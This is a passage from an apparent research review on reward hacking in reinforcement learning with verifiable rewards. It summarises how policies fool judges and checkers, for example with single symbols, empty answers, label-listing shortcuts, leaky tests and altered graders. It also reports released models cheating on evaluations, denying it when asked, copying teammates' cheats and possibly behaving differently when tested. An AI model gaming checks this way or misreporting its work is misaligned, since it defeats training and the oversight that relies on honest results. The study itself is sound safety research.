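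A larger policy hacked the judge less. Li, Wu and Liu trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH three times with the same judge, and the runs produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives. An empty response adds less reward for a policy that can already solve the problems. But a policy with 7 billion parameters can still hack a judge, as the one that replied "Thought Process:" in Zhao and colleagues' run did.

### Why accuracy on a test set gave no protection

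Huang and colleagues' checker became more accurate, but a policy still hacked it. A fixed test set measures how a checker handles the responses that models usually write, nearly all of which try to answer the question. If one response in 10,000 is just a brace, wrongly accepting it lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. But training makes any response more common if it gets a higher reward than the alternatives.

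A rough calculation shows when a junk response pays. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct answers, 1% of ordinary wrong ones and 30% of responses that consist of a single symbol. The last figure is close to what Huang and colleagues measured for their fine-tuned checker. If the policy solves a question with probability p, an honest attempt earns

0.95p + 0.01(1 − p)

on average, while the symbol earns 0.30. The symbol pays better whenever p is below about 31%. A policy therefore has a reason to hack on hard questions long before it has one on easy ones, and the checker's good record on ordinary answers makes almost no difference.

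The policy also has many chances to find such a response. Huang and colleagues sampled 8 rollouts for each of 1,024 questions in every training batch, or about 3.7 million rollouts over 450 batches, while their test set had 2,000 responses for each dataset. Even a response with a probability of one in a million would probably appear a few times during training.

Fine-tuning may have made the checker easier to fool. The training examples came from another model's genuine attempts, so the checker learned to recognise unusual correct answers but got little practice at rejecting junk. Huang and colleagues later tested their checkers with 13 kinds of junk or manipulative response, such as claims that the answer is correct. On average, these attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time before fine-tuning and 18.8% after it.

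Tests with known attacks do not reliably predict what happens in training. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted single symbols 23.6% of the time, yet the policy did not exploit it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to do so, but they used the same kind of policy in both runs, so weakness cannot be the whole explanation. Chance may have determined whether the policy found a response that worked.

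Li, Wu and Liu found mismatches in both directions. They searched for short strings that make general-purpose judges answer "yes", then tested them on four judges that other teams had trained specifically to check answers. One of these, Omni-Judge, accepted at least one string on more than 96% of questions in each of three mathematics sets. But when they trained a small policy against Omni-Judge, the policy did not collapse, because it never produced those strings and the judge rejected the empty strings it did produce.

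General-Verifier, by contrast, accepted a string from the pool on fewer than 4% of questions in every dataset, but all five runs that used it as the reward collapsed. About half of the responses were false positives. When a response ended before giving an answer, the checker supplied one in its reasoning and approved it, as Huang and colleagues' checker had done when it turned a brace into {0.3}.

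Two tests of the same checker can disagree. Zhao and colleagues found that General-Verifier accepted a blank space on 66.8% of MATH questions, but Li, Wu and Liu recorded almost no errors when they gave it the same study's ten empty responses. Qwen2.5-72B also looked very vulnerable in Zhao and colleagues' test, but accepted single symbols only 0.4% of the time in Huang and colleagues' test. The prompts may explain the second disagreement, since Huang and colleagues' usual prompt for general-purpose judges left out the question and included an instruction to reject nonsense.

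How a trainer uses a checker also matters. On Skywork-OR1, Huang and colleagues ran General-Verifier after Math-Verify and saw no sign of hacking. They reached 60.6%, compared with 58.7% for Math-Verify alone. Their policy was much larger than the one in Li, Wu and Liu's runs, and it could already get most of its reward from the matcher by solving problems.

One model-based checker, xVerify, did well on every measure. It gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, and its 3-billion-parameter version accepted only 0.4% of Huang and colleagues' attacks. When they trained a policy with it, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward up to the last measurement, at step 550.

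Huang and colleagues give two possible reasons. A checker that writes no reasoning has no intermediate text for a response to steer, and training on a plain choice between correct and incorrect may teach it to ignore irrelevant features. Other results favour the second reason. The judge in Li, Wu and Liu's runs also gave its verdict in a single token, and policies still hacked it, so leaving out the reasoning is not enough to make a judge safe. When Zhao and colleagues let judges reason first and took the majority of five verdicts, the average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

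### Judging an agent's actions

Judging is harder when the policy is an agent that carries out tasks by calling software tools. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) has 800 tasks in a simulated smartphone, such as updating contacts or booking a cab. On 450 recorded attempts that people had labelled, a model judge on its own had a precision of 0.53, so nearly half of the attempts it accepted were wrong. It also rejected 17% of the correct attempts.

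Froger and colleagues' checker compares every action that changes something on the phone with a list of required actions. Fixed details, such as an identification number, must match exactly. A model judges only the flexible parts, such as the wording of a message, and they added checks against hacking to that step. This raised precision to 0.99 and recall to 0.95.

The design limits the damage a lenient judge can do, because even if the judge accepts an empty message, the agent still has to send it to the right person at the right time. But the 0.99 comes from a fixed set of attempts by agents that had not trained against this checker so, as with the mathematics judges, it does not show how well the checker would work during training.

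### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

When a judge scores responses against a rubric, a policy can earn undeserved reward in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the response does not meet, or the rubric may leave something out, so that a poor response meets every criterion.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured judge errors and rubric faults separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with GRPO, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models from different companies served as the oracle. They isolated the judge's errors by having the oracle models apply the same rubric to the same responses. They isolated faults in the rubric by comparing verdicts from strong judges using the rubric with verdicts from strong judges rating the response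 as a whole.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini graded more leniently than the oracle on 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 4.8% and 5.5%. During training, the reward from GPT-4o-mini rose sharply while the oracle's reward levelled off.

Every 25 iterations, Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three oracle models rejected:

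| Judge during training | Medical | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

This share can rise even if the policy learns no tricks. As the policy runs out of real improvements, random changes in the judge's verdicts account for more of its new credits. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, are stronger evidence. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

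Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to help sort more than 53,000 cases in which a judge wrongly credited a response. In 36% of them, the criterion required several things and the response supplied only some. For example, a judge might credit "advises rest and explains when to see a doctor" to a response that only advises rest. In 35%, the judge credited something the response left unsaid, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related but different point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, and those proportions hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more of what each judge already tended to accept, rather than a new kind of exploit.

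Training with a stronger judge did not solve the problem with the rubrics. Strong judges that used the rubric still preferred the trained policy's responses, while those that rated responses as a whole preferred the original model's. The trained policy had improved mainly on completeness and on criteria about whether a response contains something, but its responses had become less factually correct, relevant and concise.

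The scoring rule makes this outcome likely because rubrics favour responses that cover more points, and no criterion in these datasets had a negative weight to discourage false or irrelevant points. Even an error-free judge would therefore reward a policy for saying more.

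## When the check is exact but tests only part of the task

Like a rubric, a program may test only part of a task. Even if everything it checks is judged correctly, it may accept answers that nobody wanted. These answers are false positives even though the program has no bug. Training is most likely to make them more common when one kind of answer passes the check on every question.

### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

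Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a task in which the model must infer a short, general logical rule from labelled examples. Each example is a train, described by its cars and labelled eastbound or westbound. In the simplest question, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. A good answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. But a model can also answer "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound", which repeats the labels without explaining them.

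Extensional checking applies the answer to the trains in the question. The answer passes if it labels every eastbound train as eastbound and no westbound train as eastbound, so the rule about red cars and the list of train names both pass. Isomorphic checking first renames every train and car but keeps colours and other properties the same. For example, train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1. The rule still gives the right labels, because t1 has a red car. The list fails, because it refers to train0, a name that no longer exists.

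Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the extensional check and fails the isomorphic one. This needs only the final answer, so it also works on models whose developers keep the parameters and reasoning secret. They gave each model 1,000 questions at 20 levels of difficulty and took one answer to each:

| Model | Correct rules, hardest 250 questions | Shortcuts, easier 500 | Shortcuts, harder 500 |
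| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 1 | 82 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 37 | 331 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3 | 10 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.5, two other GPT-4 models and three Ministral models also took no shortcuts. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR. Every model that took shortcuts belongs to that group, although Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. But RLVR is not sufficient to cause the behaviour, since the two OLMo-3 models were trained with it and took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1 32B had a longer run of the same training and took 13, which suggests that the behaviour can emerge late.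 However, 13 is a small number, and the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

More than nine in ten shortcuts came from the harder half of the questions. GPT-5 nano took shortcuts on 184 of the hardest 250 questions and on none of the easiest 250. Training on an extensional check would explain this, because listing, like the junk answers that model judges wrongly accept, raises the reward most on questions that the policy would otherwise fail.

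GPT-5 mini also took more shortcuts at higher reasoning effort, going from none at low effort to 32 at medium and 83 at high. Helff and colleagues suggest that some of the extra computation may go into exploiting the checker. Most of it still seems to have gone into the task. On the hardest 250 questions, going from low to high effort raised the number of correct rules from about 20 to about 110 and the number of shortcuts from 0 to 59.

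Some shortcuts were harder to spot. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote what looks like a rule, but its condition was that the train contains one of several cars listed by name. Helff and colleagues worry that training may favour hiding the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 put its list in the form of a rule because the question asked for one. We can't tell from the answer alone which explanation is right.

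To find out whether the checker causes the behaviour, Helff and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model twice, each time starting from a version that had not yet had RLVR. The runs differed only in the checker that set the reward. In the run with extensional checking, they also scored the answers with the isomorphic check. The two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional reward kept rising while the isomorphic score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart, with a maximum reward of 10. In the run with isomorphic checking, the gap stayed near zero.

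The run with extensional checking is a clear case of reward hacking. The delay may mean that lists were rare at first, or that the policy started producing them only after it had learned the easier questions. Each checker had only one run, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen.

A model could still pass the isomorphic check if it described each eastbound train by its properties instead of its name, as in "eastbound if it has a short red car, or three long blue cars, or an empty green one". Renaming the trains does not affect such a list, although the list may explain no more than a list of names does. The instructions ask for a minimal rule, but neither check measures length. A policy that learned to write such lists would score equally well on both checks, so the near-zero gap between the scores does not rule out this behavior.

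### Programs that pass too few tests

Unit tests have a similar limit. They can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right, so a faulty program that passes them still earns the reward. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how this affects training on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks averaging about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

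Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter coding model in two ways on 250 tasks, with five seeds of 400 steps each. Zhang rewarded one version for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the method and the success criterion before seeing any results.

The version trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. When Zhang scored both versions on 292 new tasks using the extra tests, the version trained on the original tests was only 0.20 points behind. The 90% confidence interval for this difference runs from 0.42 points in its favour to 0.74 points against it, well within the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance. Both versions improved on the original model. The weak tests therefore inflated the reward but did little measurable harm to what the model learned.

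The extra tests are also imperfect. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that 47.57% were wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The original tests therefore rewarded many incorrect programs, but some of the 8.37 points must come from correct programs that the extra tests reject.

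Of the programs that passed the original tests, 14.5% failed the extra ones in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last quarter. Zhang found no reliable trend in this share, which should have grown if the policy had been learning to exploit the tests.

Two further findings support this reading. Zhang identified 11 persistent sources of false positives and sampled new programs from the models as they were before training. In 9 of the 11 cases, the programs that passed by mistake gave the same characteristic wrong output at least as often before training as after. In the largest case, all 55 programs that were actually wrong were different, so the policy had not converged on one trick. Zhang calls this selection, because the tests let through mistakes that the model was already making.

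The way GRPO computes advantages explains part of the result. Suppose a group of eight programs has three that are correct, two that are wrong but pass the check, and three that fail. All five accepted programs get an advantage of 0.77, and the other three get −1.29. These advantages reward the two wrong programs but don't favor them over the correct ones.

This does not explain every group, because in 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so the whole positive advantage went to code that failed the extra tests. Even so, these mistakes did not spread, probably because each one is rewarded on only one task. An off-by-one error that passes the tests for one function does not help with the next. By contrast, listing the labels of trains works on every question, so each success strengthens the same habit.

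Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models. The share of false positives was again flat in Llama-3.2-1B and fell slightly in deepseek-coder-1.3b. It didn't grow in 800-step runs either, with three seeds per model. The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.2-1B, because the test would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

On 47 new tasks whose original tests were known to be weak, the first model was 1.60 points worse after training on the original tests. But deepseek-coder was 1.39 points better, so this possible harm did not replicate. All three models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find a way to pass weak tests that works on many tasks.

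Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, built a task in which one unchecked answer earns a reward on every question. The model sees a Python function and must decide whether it is correct. If it answers "buggy", it has to supply an input on which the function fails, and a program checks that input. If it answers "correct", it gets a smaller reward b without any check, even if the function is faulty. They deliberately left this answer unchecked so that every faulty function would stand in for one whose faults the tests miss.

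When a program is faulty, the answer "correct" is false but always earns a reward of b. Looking for a failing input earns a reward of r with probability p, the model's success rate, so it earns more on average when pr is greater than b. One of the models initially found a valid input in 73.5% of its attempts, so with r = 1 the break-even value of b is 0.735.

They tested this rule in seven settings, including code, logic problems and a task where the model could answer "I don't know". No run that started with pr above b ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest answer in at most 20% of the cases where it is right. Runs that started below the threshold usually collapsed, unless training raised the model's success rate quickly enough. A larger reward for the honest answer helps only up to a point. When pr was three times b, their two code models labelled too many programs buggy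 and accepted only 45% and 52% of the correct ones.

### Graders that the policy can alter

In some environments the policy's code can affect the grader itself. A passing check then shows only that the grader reported success, which the policy can cause without doing the task. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) built one such environment, Countdown-Code, which *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes as a controlled setting where the reward can be separated from true success.

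According to Gupta and Joshi, when Khalifa and colleagues used reinforcement learning alone, hacking appeared in two of eight cases and true performance stalled. When the models had first gone through supervised fine-tuning, hacking appeared in two of six cases and true performance collapsed. Hacking peaked at 80% to 90% of rollouts.

Zhang says that contaminated distillation data seeded the hacking in this work. Distillation trains a student model to imitate another model's responses, so the student can learn any hacks in those responses before its own reinforcement learning begins. The difference between two out of six and two out of eight is too small to show that contaminated data makes hacking more likely, but the work does show that the first hack need not come from the student's own exploration.

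Training can reinforce an inherited hack even when it is rare. If 1% of rollouts contain a hack, about 7.7% of groups of eight contain at least one. If every honest attempt in a group fails, a single successful hack is the only rollout with a positive advantage.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, also trained models that could alter their grader. Gupta and Joshi describe a rebound during training, in which hacking fails, becomes less common, and then returns and succeeds. In the run with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the hack rate reached 99.9%, while the model properly solved only 1.2% of the problems on the first attempt.

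The early drop in attempted hacks occurs because failed hacks earn no reward. A drop during training is therefore weak evidence that the policy has stopped hacking for good, since it may only mean that the first attempts failed.

### Following the constraint and ignoring the request

Programs can also check whether a response follows formal instructions, such as a word limit or a required keyword, but they cannot easily check whether it answers the question. In an example from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a substantial explanation when it received a request by itself, and model judges rated it 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model answered only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The judges rated this answer 2.00, but the program gave it full credit.

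Yoon and colleagues express the missing part with Bayes' rule. If x is the request, c the constraints and y the response, then

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x)

The first factor on the right is the probability that the response satisfies the constraints. The second is the probability of giving this response to the request without the constraints, which is low for a string of unexplained numbers. The usual reward is the share of constraints that the response meets, so it serves as a proxy for the first factor and omits the second.

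They trained three models in a total of five configurations, with and without a thinking mode, on prompts with one to five constraints. The models had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives averages on IFBench, a benchmark of such instructions:

| Model | Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | Response quality (1–10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.98 | 4.51 |
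| After training on the constraint reward | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| After training with an added likelihood term | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Quality fell in all five configurations. Some loss may be unavoidable, since a good explanation is harder to write with exactly five numbers in it. Yoon and colleagues therefore looked at prompts where the original model had missed a constraint and the trained model met it. Quality on these prompts fell by 2.05 points with the ordinary reward and by 0.28 with the likelihood term. The two methods fixed different sets of prompts, so the comparison is not exact, but most of the 2.05-point loss was probably avoidable.

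The likelihood term gives a bonus when the response is about as probable under the original model, given the request alone, as that model's own answers. Training with this bonus kept less than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction that the ordinary reward produced. Much of that gain may therefore have come from responses that met the constraints more easily by answering less of the request. The bonus needs an upper limit because a policy rewarded for ever higher likelihood learns to write repetitive, predictable text.

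Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in publicly available models. They compared three OLMo 3 models before and after the RLVR stage, which included instruction following among other tasks. All three satisfied more constraints after RLVR but gave worse responses. Because this stage mixed several tasks, the cause is less certain than in Yoon and colleagues' own training runs.

Their quality scores come from model judges, which have their own biases. Independent benchmarks with detailed rubrics give the scores some support. Training on the constraint reward alone improved on the original model in only 14 of 45 comparisons.

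### How often released models cheat

Tests of finished models show whether such behaviour persists through the rest of development, but they rarely show which part of training caused it. In these tests, a run usually counts as cheating if the model breaks the rules of the task or achieves the measured result without doing the work.

In June 2025, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described models from several developers that exploited faults in METR's scoring code or subverted the task set-up. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies, so misunderstanding the task does not explain the behaviour. Gupta and Joshi cite a later benchmark of tool-using agents with script-based graders, in which 13 frontier models had exploit rates from 0% to 22.3%.

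Cheating remained common in tests published in the summer of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute gave cybersecurity tasks to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, reports that the models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, with Claude Mythos Preview the lowest and GPT-5.4 the highest. Most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

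*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of passing runs. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but solved only 26.1% of the tasks legitimately. The 37.1% figure is higher than the British rate, but the two are not directly comparable, because the British rate is a share of all runs rather than of successful ones.

The newest results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched at the start of December 2026. It covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage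 deleted a file that another team was still using.

The table combines rates from the tracker with others that Faisal and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) report from the same test:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
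| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered the results on 6 December under a headline calling the two companies' newest models far less likely to cheat. The test supports that claim as a comparison with other developers' models. With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% means little, but chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

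It is less clear that the companies' own models have improved. The British institute recorded cheating in 12.6% of runs by GPT-5.6 Sol in July, compared with 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, but the institute used cybersecurity tasks and different rules, so the difference is weak evidence of improvement. Only testing older and newer models on the same scenarios would show whether they have improved.

Instructions and teammates can also greatly change how often agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, run in November with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. This wording may have suggested that only passing the tests mattered. Agents also copied each other. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat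 succeed, 94% cheated too, including agents that rarely cheated when working alone. A low cheating rate for a single agent on an ordinary task may therefore not hold for a team.

A model may also behave better when a scenario looks like a test, in which case its measured rate understates how often it cheats in ordinary use. The ranking may be misleading too, because the models that cheat least in the test could be the best at recognising one. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which keeps them out of training data, but a model can still notice that a situation looks artificial.

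Recognising a test could also raise the measured rate, if a model cheats more freely when it thinks nothing is at stake. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning models on mild hacks led them to attempt seriously harmful ones in other tests, and notes that awareness of being evaluated may have contributed. The low rates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are therefore good evidence of how they behave in Gray Swan's scenarios, but weaker evidence of how they behave in real use. Running the same tasks with and without signs of a test, or auditing records of real use, would show how large the difference is.

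## Why a checkable reward limits hacking without ending it

A pass-or-fail reward caps what a policy can gain from a wrong answer, but a wrong answer that passes receives the same reward as a right one. Such a reward allows very different outcomes. Weak tests did little measurable harm to Zhang's coding models, while Huang and colleagues' policy ended up answering with single symbols.

### What the reward bounds

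Moya and colleagues divide all responses into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones. Let p_G, p_H and p_N be the probabilities that the policy produces each kind, averaged over the training questions. If the checker accepts every correct response, the average reward is p = p_G + p_H, while correctness is p_G. Therefore

average reward − correctness = p_H

and the reward overstates correctness by exactly the probability of an accepted error. If the checker also rejects some correct responses, the difference is p_H minus the probability of a correct but rejected response. The two kinds of error can then cancel. A checker that wrongly accepts 10% of all responses and wrongly rejects another 10% gives an average reward equal to the true success rate.

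A checkable reward cannot exceed 1. The score from a learned reward model may have no upper limit, in which case a policy can keep raising that score by exaggerating whatever the model scores highly. Wrong answers earn reward only if the checker accepts them, and a fixed checker accepts the same set of wrong answers throughout training. An accepted wrong answer never earns more than a correct one, so a policy that already solves a question gains nothing by switching. A group of rollouts that all pass also puts no further pressure on the policy, because every advantage is zero. When the checker accepts 99% of rollouts, all eight pass in about 92% of groups of eight. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) saw training stall in this way when their checker came to accept almost every rollout.

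None of these limits protects correctness. Suppose a policy solves 80% of questions and fails the rest. Hacking can add at most 20 points to its reward. But a policy that gave only wrong answers that the checker accepts would also earn the full reward, and its correctness would have fallen from 80% to zero. Since its reward would already be at the maximum, the reward would not push it back toward correct answers.

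Moya and colleagues came close to this extreme with a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and the checker looked only at the last two digits of the result. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning, so the checker accepted responses that copied the hint, even though they were wrong. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% wrong responses that the checker accepted, and 40% responses that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

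In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Any checker that accepts some wrong answers meets this definition. Suppose one policy gives correct answers half the time and has its answers rejected the other half, while a second gives correct answers 40% of the time and wrong answers that the checker accepts 30% of the time. The second policy earns a higher reward, 0.7 against 0.5, but is correct less often.

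Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies can choose their responses at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. With a finite set of policies, a proxy can be unhackable without meeting either condition. Consider three policies for a single question, each of which always gives one response: a correct answer, an error the checker accepts, or an error it rejects. Their rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and their correctness is 1, 0 and 0. Reward and correctness never rank two of these policies in opposite orders, because the accepted error only ties with the correct answer.

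Even this protection does not hold when there are two questions. A policy that solves one question and fails the other has a total reward of 1 and one correct answer. A policy that gives both questions wrong answers that the checker accepts has a total reward of 2 and no correct answers. The second policy earns more because more of its answers pass, although neither answer earns more than a correct one would.

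Hackability means only that such a pair of policies exists. Skalse and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee that training will move from the better policy to the worse one. That depends on the kind of error the checker makes and on how the policy learns.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Random errors are the easier case. Let FPR be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong response and FNR the chance that it rejects a correct one, and suppose that nothing else about the response affects these chances. If c is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

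E[r | c] = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × c

The factor 1 − FPR − FNR is called Youden's index, or J. Gupta and Joshi point out that subtracting the group's average reward removes the constant FPR, because it is the same for every rollout. Before any division by the standard deviation, the expected advantage is then J times what an exact checker would give.

For example, suppose FPR is 0.2 and FNR is 0.3, so J is 0.5. Correct responses then earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.2. If half the rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.45, so correct responses average 0.25 above it and wrong ones 0.25 below. With an exact checker, both distances would be 0.5, so the checker's errors halve the signal but still leave it favoring correct responses.

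In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modeled how checker noise affects training. In their model, the policy learns if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets steadily worse if J is negative. As long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed.

That estimate fits the middle of training best. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which noise changes too. The table applies Rad and colleagues' formula for the difference between the average advantages of correct and wrong rollouts, which is J divided by the standard deviation, to the same example:

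| Rollouts that are correct | Difference, exact checker | Difference, J = 0.5 | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4.59 | 1.20 | 3.8 times |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.01 | 2.0 times |
| 99% | 10.05 | 1.09 | 9.3 times |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so with an exact checker it greatly magnifies a rare success or failure. A noisy checker's false verdicts keep the standard deviation large, so rare outcomes no longer stand out. Rad and colleagues' results for late training agree with this. The probability of a wrong answer eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if there are no false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/t if there are. Under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, the slowdown is a factor of two throughout.

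All of this assumes that every wrong response has the same chance of passing. The assumption fails when specific conditions trigger an error. For example, Xin audited a checker that accepts off-by-one answers only from 10,000 upwards. Egashira and colleagues note that the rate of random errors stays constant during training, while the rate of systematic errors changes as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them.

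Suppose a checker accepts every correct response and any wrong response that opens with a certain phrase. If 1% of wrong responses open with the phrase, J is 0.99, and the theory predicts almost undisturbed learning. If the phrase spreads to 90% of wrong responses, J falls to 0.1 with the same checker. J measured before training therefore depends on how the policy currently responds as much as on the checker. Because J averages over all wrong responses, it can be high even if a few of them pass every time.

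### When the hacked share grows

For errors of this kind, Moya and colleagues follow the hacked share, q = p_H/p. They assume that the policy climbs the exact gradient of the average reward, in steps so small that training is continuous, and they track the log-odds z = log(p_H/p_G), which rise whenever the hacked share does. Their result is

dz/dt = p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q|s_H − s_G|²]

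Here s_G is the gradient of log p_G, the direction in parameter space that increases the log-probability of correct responses fastest. The vectors s_H and s_N are the corresponding gradients for accepted errors and rejected responses. The hacked share grows exactly when the bracket is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the last term the hack bias and the other term leakage. The hack bias is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so the gradient favours them more as they become more common. Leakage can be positive or negative. It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. For instance, a confident opening might be more common in correct responses than in rejected ones, and more common still in accepted errors. If correct responses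 instead stand out for their careful arithmetic, and accepted errors have less of it, leakage is negative and works against the hack bias.

The smallest model has one question and one response of each kind. Each response has an independent logit, a number that a softmax converts into a probability. The vector s_H − s_G is then +1 for the accepted error's logit, −1 for the correct response's logit and 0 for the third. Its squared length is 2, so the hack bias is 2q, and the leakage is −1. The bracket is therefore 2q − 1, so the hacked share grows only if it is already above one half.

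The logit gradient is p_G(1 − p) for the correct response and p_H(1 − p) for the accepted error. Both responses have the same advantage, 1 − p, but the policy samples the more probable one more often, so its logit rises faster.

Even when the hacked share grows, correctness falls only if the shift towards accepted errors outweighs the growth in acceptance, that is, if

p × dq/dt > (1 − q) × dp/dt

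The model gives opposite results for two policies whose hacked shares are nearly the same:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the correct response | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the accepted error | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Probability of the rejected response | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Hacked share | 80% | 78% |
| Rate of change of the reward | +0.0591 | +0.0134 |
| Rate of change of correctness | +0.0073 | −0.0048 |
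| J | 0.79 | 0.125 |

Policy A still has a lot of probability on rejected responses. As training reduces it, most of that probability moves to the accepted error, but some moves to the correct response. Policy B has only 0.10 of its probability left on rejected responses, so the accepted error gains probability partly from the correct response, and correctness falls while the reward rises. J is positive for both policies, but policy B gets worse because the accepted error is far more probable than the correct response. J alone would suggest that policy B learns slowly, since correct responses earn 1 on average and wrong ones earn 0.875.

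Policy A reaches the same point if training continues. If it follows the exact gradient from its starting values, its correctness rises from 5% to a peak of about 7.3%, when the average reward is 62%. Correctness falls back to 5% by the time the reward reaches 91%, then declines towards zero. The decline slows as rejected responses run out, and late in training each halving of correctness takes about four times as long as the one before. If the correct response had started at 0.20 and the accepted error at 0.05, the hacked share would shrink towards zero instead.

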